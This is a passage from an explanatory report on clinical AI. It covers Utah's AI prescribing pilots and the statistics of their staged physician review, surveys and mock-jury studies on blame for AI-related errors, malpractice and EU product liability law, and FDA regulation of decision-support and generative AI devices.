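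Other evidence suggests that doctors may not lose skills by using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results a reassuring signal. Doctors might learn from software that keeps pointing out polyps they would have missed, or they might grow careless, and the outcome may depend on how they use it.

The Polish result is a particular concern for assistive systems because their safety depends on clinicians being able to find what the software misses. Laboratory experiments had already shown that wrong advice can mislead doctors while they are looking at it. If the Polish finding holds up, months of mostly good advice can also make doctors worse at searching on their own, and a hospital that measures only their performance with the software on won't detect the decline.

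## Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes

Utah is trying to gather evidence of how well a prescribing system performs before it acts alone, whereas hospitals often start using a model first and check its performance later, if at all. Under the state's agreements with a few companies, physicians at first approve every AI-written prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second stage, they review every prescription after the software has issued it, and eventually they review only a sample. Each system is therefore assistive at first and becomes autonomous in the second stage, even though a physician still reviews every case at that point.

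### How the state suspends its own rules

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. Under these agreements, the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against a particular product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also take part. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

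The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Despite the word "draft", all parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and the company may request one extension of up to 12 more. During that time, the division won't penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals. It also won't penalise a clinician merely because the software's renewals carry his name, if he doesn't deal directly with the patient.

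Other laws, including federal rules, still apply, and patients can sue. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement of the product, so the state's signature isn't evidence that the software is safe. Doctronic needs written permission to mention the agreement in advertising.

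### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over. Otherwise the software asks the patient why she takes the drug, whether it works, what else she takes, whether she has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether she has had the necessary blood tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case.

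The software relies heavily on the patient's answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual clinic. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that the software can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

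Physicians must approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and review renewals afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first phase therefore requires physician involvement, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described the pilot as working without it.

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to keep a patient on a drug they have taken for years.

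### The licensing board's protest

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In its letter, the board argued that a refill requires clinical judgement because it is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still helps. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

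The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replies that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It calls the board's role advisory and invites the board to examine the results. Physicians did review every renewal in the first phase, but that doesn't answer the board's objection to software that authorises refills alone. The board's case also has a weakness, because Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and the software's interview may be more thorough than that. HealthDay (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

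### Results from the first five months

After about three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic analysed the cases in which a physician disagreed with the software and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

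TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the five-month figures as percentages. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they are:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 65 renewals matter most for safety, because an unsupervised system would have sent them to the pharmacy without the further information the physicians wanted, such as a laboratory result. Many of the missing results might have been normal, so the 65 shouldn't be read as a count of harmful prescriptions. In the other 87 disagreements, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. Such escalations take physicians' time and may delay a patient's medicine, but the office says it is in no rush to reduce them.

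Physicians saw all these cases before the patient got the drug, so the results come entirely from assistive use.

### Nolla Health and the other new pilots

In Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an app writes first-time prescriptions for acne. This is a harder task because the software must assess the condition as well as choose a drug. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and selects one of eight topical medicines. The pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

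Both companies reduce review in three stages:

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Checks a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Press accounts of Nolla's schedule differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, for example, reports daily reviews in the second stage, while HealthDay reports weekly reviews, which would catch mistakes later.

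Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements, says that two physicians review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with the reviewing physician in at least 95% of cases. It must also miss no "hard stops", patients it should escalate because the drug is unsuitable for them. Doctronic's agreement also lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure. The 91% agreement on Doctronic's recommended renewals would fall below Nolla's threshold.

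The board's protest may have influenced how the state handled Nolla. The company was the first to meet the board before approval, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

Utah announced two other pilots at the same time. August AI's software will refill long-term medicines for stable adults. Like Doctronic's, it can't start a drug or change a dose, but it also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and then draft home exercise plans. Physical therapists will review the plans at first. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

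### What the stages can detect

Suppose that every prescription has the same probability $p$ of a serious error, and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The chance that $n$ prescriptions contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after $n$ error-free cases, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

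$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if Nolla's reviewers find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit is 0.6%. Doctronic's stages are larger, and if they also turned up no serious errors, the limit would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250.

The early stages are better at detecting common faults. If physicians agreed with Nolla's AI only 90% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% threshold in 100 cases.

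But only patients who have a hard stop can show whether the AI misses one. Suppose five of the first 100 patients are unsuitable for the drug and the AI catches all five. It could still be missing 45% of such patients, because a system with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of catching five in a row. Doctronic's list contains more than 170 drugs, so the 250 patients in its first phase would average fewer than two per drug, and the software may start to renew some drugs alone before a physician has checked any of their renewals.

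In the last stage, most errors go unseen. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 has a serious error. A 10% sample contains 100 prescriptions, and the chance that it includes at least one error is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5%. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, the chance is 4.9%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such error, physicians would have to review about 3,000 prescriptions. At 100 a month, that would take 30 months, and about 30 patients would have received a faulty prescription by then. Nolla's pilot lasts a year, though the state could renew it for two more.

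A sample can still reveal a sudden deterioration. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include an error. But physicians who check monthly might not discover the problem for weeks.

### How much harm an error could do

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends the pilot on the grounds that topical acne treatments are fairly safe. They usually do nothing worse than irritate the skin or dry it out, and pharmacies already sell some of them without a prescription. The low risk is a good reason to accept a smaller test. Even at an error rate of 3%, most affected patients would have sore skin until they stopped using the cream. The argument is weaker if the software overlooks a pregnancy or mistakes another skin disease for acne.

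Doctronic's list is harder to defend on these grounds. It includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has started to bleed could be fatal, but so could leaving a patient without the drug. The agreement applies the same review stages to blood thinners as to vitamin D.

John Whyte of the American Medical Association has objected to both pilots. He told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. He said of Nolla's pilot that AI tools practising alone should meet very high standards, as humans must, and that he doubts they can. The published results don't prove him wrong, since they include no unsupervised prescribing. But if patients can buy some acne treatments without seeing a doctor, software that recommends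 those treatments isn't unacceptable just because no doctor is involved.

### Agreement with physicians as a measure of safety

In Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physician judges a renewal on the information the AI gathered. If the patient forgets to mention a new drug and the AI doesn't discover it, the AI and the physician may both approve a dangerous combination, and the case will count as agreement. Reviewers may also accept a mistake because they have seen the AI's recommendation, as clinicians did in the experiments on automation bias. Doctronic's agreement with Utah doesn't require reviewers to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's.

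Easy cases also raise the agreement rate. If 95% of Nolla's patients were suitable for the drug the software chose, a system that never escalated anyone would agree with physicians 95% of the time. The rule against missed hard stops is therefore essential, but the first 100 patients may include too few unsuitable ones to test it well.

Nolla claims its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If both figures describe the same tests, the AI could have disagreed with doctors in about 400 cases, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether any of those disagreements were dangerous.

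Physicians also disagree with one another, so 91% might be poor, or it might be as high as the agreement between two doctors. Nolla's first stage could help settle this for acne if its two reviewers judge each case separately, because the company could then report how often they agree.

Patients' health would be a better measure, but using it requires follow-up and a comparison with ordinary care. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher, found no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic's system after deployment, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

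### Logs, updates and the power to stop a pilot

Doctronic has promised to log every decision point. Its monthly reports to the state must include the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, what users complained about, and excerpts from randomly chosen cases. An investigator could use the logs to establish what a patient told the software and what it decided. Any reasoning the AI wrote down is less reliable evidence, because language models often leave out what drove their answers.

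The records of harm are weaker. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, and Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of. But if a patient goes to hospital with bleeding, her doctors may not know that software renewed her prescription, and may never contact the company. Doctronic's agreement also exempts the software from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Pharmacists do see that an AI issued the renewal, so researchers might be able to trace these prescriptions and link them to hospital records.

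The staged approach works only if the system stays much the same. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates to its clinical guidelines and says patients' outcomes will feed into the AI's training, but the proposal doesn't require a changed system to return to the first phase. In the commentary that TechTarget describes, Mello warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

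Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. State law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, also allows immediate removal of a company that breaks the terms. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a physician in an individual case, and the licensing board can only advise. The agreement sets no error rate or number of injuries at which the pilot must stop. It leaves that decision to the office, whose stated aims include both protecting the public and fostering innovation.

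## Surveys, mock juries and the law on who answers for an error

Utah's agreements protect companies and clinicians from certain penalties, but an injured patient can still sue. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have asked patients, clinicians and the public what they would accept and whom they would blame. The answers show what people value but not whether a system is safe, and they can change greatly with the question's wording.

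### Accuracy against explanation

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report on two citizens' juries held in England in 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

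The jurors then chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, while C was more accurate than an expert and gave none. The 36 votes in each scenario were:

| | Diagnosing stroke | Matching kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
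| B: partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors thought accuracy would save lives and prevent wasted kidneys. One compared a transplant to a lottery, in which the winner doesn't need to know the order of the balls. Of the 36 jurors, 26 thought it at least fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation in criminal justice, compared with 10 for stroke.

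These votes support the argument that patients need to know how often a system is wrong more than how it works. But the jurors knew for certain which system was most accurate, because the organisers had told them. A hospital choosing a model may have only the results of a test that missed a fault, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia project. Rudin would also reject the premise that accuracy requires giving up explanation.

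Other surveys seem to contradict the mock jury results. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked Danes to choose between AI systems that differed in several features. Whether a physician remained responsible accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explanation for 27.3% and performance for 6.6%. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a similar survey of dermatology patients, in which explainability (26.6%) also outweighed accuracy (20.6%).

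Such percentages depend on the options in the survey. If $r_j$ is the difference in appeal between the best and worst options for feature $j$, its importance is

$$I_j = \frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that the options they offered influenced their result. For example, if a patient values each percentage point of accuracy at 1 unit and an explanation at 10, a survey offering accuracies of 90% and 92% gives accuracy 2/12 of the weight, or 17%. A survey offering 80% and 100% gives it 20/30, or 67%, although the patient's values are the same. The low figure for performance therefore doesn't mean that Danes would accept a much less accurate system in return for an explanation.

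The instructions participants receive also matter. In one experiment in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, researchers told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable and asked them to set the balance between accuracy and explainability on a slider. Participants put accuracy first.

Yet people don't choose on accuracy alone. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment that offered people a free stress diagnosis. Of those told that a clinician would make the diagnosis, 40% enrolled, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would. Both groups read the same accuracy figures.

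### Whom people expect to answer for autonomous systems

*The Clinician's Veto*, by LaRocco and colleagues, surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, on whether AI should be allowed to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. At most 5% supported this for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with them. Most would therefore oppose what Utah is trying, especially the renewal of blood thinners.

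About two-thirds said they would permit AI prescribing only if the software had calibrated confidence scores and handed over cases when its confidence was low.

The clinicians also read four accounts of a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that AI had prescribed. They rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5. On average, they held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient. They rated the patient lowest, even though she had consented to the use of AI.

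LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept liability only when the software shows enough about its decision for them to make a judgement. The accounts can't establish this, because two things varied together. In two accounts, the software displayed its confidence level, and the clinician reviewed the prescription and agreed with it. In the other two, neither happened. Respondents may have held the clinician more responsible in the first two because she had approved the drug. Most respondents also worked for one university-linked hospital system, and people with strong objections to AI may have been more likely to reply.

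*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States about agentic AI, software that carries out tasks in several steps. Most were developers or researchers, and only a few were interviewed as clinical users. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means, and the researchers think this lets everyone place responsibility elsewhere. Developers can call the system a mere tool, hospitals can point to the vendor's promises of autonomy, and the clinician is left with the liability. The researchers call this a "double bind" for the clinician, because a patient may blame her for following the system's bad advice or for ignoring its good advice.

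They also conclude that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical care, because nearly every participant said current systems need human oversight. The software these participants knew may have needed it, but LumineticsCore had been giving diagnoses without a clinician's approval for years.

Patients' views are less uniform. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK about possible harms from medical AI, using an emergency-department triage system as an example. Seventeen of the participants belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. Eleven participants trusted medical AI with reservations or only sometimes, and four didn't trust it. All 20 wanted to know when AI was involved, and many wanted to know how it had reached a decision. They disagreed about whether a professional should review every output. They thought many parties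 shared responsibility for preventing harm, but placed it mainly with regulators.

A sample of 20 can't show how common these views are, but it can identify concerns that a multiple-choice survey might omit. Fifteen participants worried about unequal access, while 11 mentioned accuracy. Several feared that software wouldn't understand their accent or would treat their description of symptoms as less credible. An explanation that lists the patient's recorded symptoms wouldn't reveal that the software had misheard the patient.

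### What mock jurors think of a missed finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame when a radiologist makes a mistake. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. For the brain bleed, the shares who sided with the patient were:

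| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate was given | 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | nearly 75% |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, since no condition can have had many more than 260 people. Agreement with the AI therefore gave the radiologist little protection until participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong.

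The radiologist's own conduct also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, in which AI had flagged the brain scan but the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. She made the same mistake in both versions, but the earlier reading showed that she had formed her own view. Reading every scan twice takes time, though, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

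These results give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's positive findings even when they think the AI is wrong. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient does have a bleed, the flag may be used against her. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan but is less likely to sue. Fear of liability could therefore make automation bias worse. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

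Advice about treatment creates a different problem, because AI may recommend something other than standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected such advice and harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The case concerned a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

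| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. They rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but for the German physicians the 90% confidence interval includes a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the difference found for standard advice (0.72).

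The experiments are good evidence that an AI's output can change how people judge a doctor's mistake, but they can't predict how often the doctor would lose. In a real trial, jurors hear from opposing lawyers and experts and deliberate with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments also didn't compare opaque systems with explainable ones, so they don't show whether an explanation would have helped the doctor's defence.

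### Negligence law and assistive systems

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. American juries usually decide between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint an independent expert whose opinion is often decisive. Because of this difference, Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed German physicians.

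When an AI system is assistive, the clinician makes the decision and usually answers for it. The legal question is whether a reasonable practitioner would have acted as she did, so her inability to inspect the model doesn't excuse her. She may have acted reasonably if she relied on a well-tested tool for a suitable patient, but not if she ignored symptoms that contradicted its output. Her hospital can also be liable, either as her employer or for its own carelessness, such as installing a tool without checking that it worked there.

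Opacity is a bigger obstacle to suing the maker than to suing the doctor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, says opacity makes the cause of an error harder to establish. A patient can show that a radiologist overlooked a visible bleed without knowing anything about the software, but to show that the software was defective, she may need the maker's test results and an expert to interpret them. American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and a maker can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then made her own decision. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, found in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

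Radiologists are divided about whether this is fair. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How far responsibility moves to the maker

The case for blaming a clinician is much weaker when an autonomous system makes the diagnosis. Under the American Medical Association's policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and they must accept that liability, carry suitable insurance and put the commitment in their agreements with users. The association also holds that anyone who mandates the use of an AI system, and so prevents doctors from reducing its risks, should bear the resulting liability.

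Some makers have agreed to this. The company behind LumineticsCore, whose founder Abramoff takes the same view, has said it carries malpractice insurance. The shift is real but covers only the software's part in the patient's care. A clinic could still be negligent if it lost a referral or used the system on patients outside its intended use.

The association's policy isn't law either. A contract can settle whether the maker or the clinic ultimately pays, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing both. A maker's promise to pay is also worth little if the maker goes bankrupt without insurance.

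The maker can also avoid much of this responsibility by selling the same software as an assistive tool. A family doctor who had to approve retinal diagnoses but could not grade the photographs would then be an obvious person to sue, even if her approval did little to protect the patient. A required signature is therefore weak grounds for holding a clinician responsible unless she has the evidence and time to disagree with the software.

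### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to sue product makers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. If a defective AI model is part of a larger product, the model's maker can be liable too, which matters for triage tools built on another company's foundation model.

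Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output is not necessarily a defect. IDx-DR missed about 13% of cases in its main trial, so a missed case may be within the error rate that its maker reported. The patient's claim would be stronger if the software missed 40% of cases among people like her and the maker hadn't said so.

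She would need the maker's data to find this out. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective.

Another presumption deals directly with opacity. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions are met:

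- Proving them is excessively difficult for the patient, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the maker has disclosed its evidence.
- The patient shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and it also mentions cases where a patient would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But complexity alone isn't enough, because a patient who shows only that an opaque system was used and that she later fell ill hasn't shown that a defect was likely.

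The maker can rebut either presumption, most obviously with audit records. Suppose software clears a chest X-ray and the patient is diagnosed with lung cancer a year later. If the maker has kept the image, the output and the software version, it can rerun the case and compare the system's error rate among similar patients with the rate it published.

Version records also matter to a maker's legal defence. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from its own software update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore needs to know which version produced each patient's result.

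The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the maker has, so a company might choose not to log its system's outputs in case they could prove a defect. That would be risky, because missing logs could make the patient's case harder to prove, which would help her meet the first condition for the presumption. If she could also show that a defect was likely, the maker would have to rebut the presumption without its best evidence.

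## What regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require

Regulators try to keep unsafe software from reaching patients, whereas liability law deals with errors after they have injured someone. Regulators can require that an opaque system come with an explanation, that a clinician review its outputs, or that its maker prove it performs well. American law comes closest to requiring an explanation, but only from makers who want to avoid FDA review.

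### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the law on medical devices. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices that record signals, such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
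3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The first criterion rules out software that reads X-rays or retinal photographs, even if it explains its results well. The third rules out software that advises patients. The fourth therefore matters mostly for tools that use records and text to advise clinicians, such as a program that suggests drug doses.

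The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The FDA also considers whether the professional can review the basis of the recommendation, but it doesn't expect the professional to follow the model's calculations. It recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended patients, the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual patient data.

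A maker could supply all this for a model that nobody can interpret, but it might not be enough. A doctor who knows that a program learned from 200,000 patients still can't tell why it recommends halving this patient's dose. It helps if the program quotes the guideline it relies on, because she can compare the quotation with the patient's record, even if the quotation doesn't faithfully explain the recommendation.

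The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured software that offered several options over software that gave a single answer. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. The FDA has not created a new exemption and can reverse this decision. In the experiments on clinicians, lists of options didn't protect doctors from wrong advice, so there is little reason to regret the change.

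Time-critical software usually fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician with minutes to act can't review the basis of an alert. The 2022 guidance listed software that warns staff of sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. Hospitals nevertheless adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which did not have FDA clearance.

### Software that counts as a device

Software that fails the test may need the FDA's authorisation before sale. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually submit a 510(k) notification showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, as LumineticsCore did in 2018, and later products can claim equivalence to that device. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled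 devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

These regulatory routes generally don't require makers to explain individual outputs. The FDA asks for evidence of performance, but makers can meet part of that requirement by showing that a device is equivalent to an older product, so many devices reach the market without a clinical trial.

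Authorisation applies to a particular version of the software, which complicates later improvements. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree changes with the FDA in advance. It describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a retinal model for a new camera and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of patients. The first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

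A plan of this kind works for changes the maker controls, but not for unannounced changes by the owner of a foundation model.

The clearance of UpDoc in December 2025 indicates what the FDA will accept from a language model under existing law. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the product as narrow, supervised by clinicians, and built as a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol. In such a design, the language model talks with the patient, but fixed rules determine what happens next. Reviewers can read and test those rules, which reduces the harm the opaque model can cause. However, if the model mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the rules will still be applied to the wrong number.

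Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, treats UpDoc as a precedent. But MedTech Dive reported after UpDoc's clearance that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc may not have been on sale yet, or the reporter may not have counted a model confined to conversation.

### Independence of action and consequence of error

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington points out that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance that followed.

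The paper places each software function on a grid. One axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts, in four levels:

- it gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease
- it directs someone to act, such as by telling a patient to go to an emergency department
- it acts under a clinician's supervision
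- it acts autonomously

Risk rises along both axes. When software only provides information, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice about chest pain or an insulin dose ranks high. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving stroke treatment, which can cause fatal bleeding.

Makers can't lower a product's ranking just by adding a disclaimer. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also judge chatbots on realistic conversations, since a conversation that starts with general information may end with the chatbot telling the patient what to do.

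Whether the user can check the output matters too. The FDA asks whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, and whether software for generalists carries more than software for specialists. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also cites measurement and laboratory functions, whose users may have no way to tell whether a number is right. The user's ability to check the output is a better guide to danger than the presence of a clinician, because a family doctor who can't grade retinal photographs is in much the same position as the patient.

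In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, which weighs the probability and severity of harm. She reasons that a more autonomous device gets less oversight, so its errors are more likely to do harm. That holds for one device used in two ways, but not always for two different devices. If supervised software errs on 5% of cases and the clinician catches 60% of the errors, 2% of cases still contain an error. Autonomous software that errs on 1% of cases leaves half as many errors. The grid is therefore a reasonable way to decide how much evidence a maker must provide, but it doesn't measure how safe the device turns out to be.

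Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, how much evidence is needed for each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes. A company can use the grid to work out that its product is riskier than another, but not to learn what it has to do as a result.

### Ten elements to test

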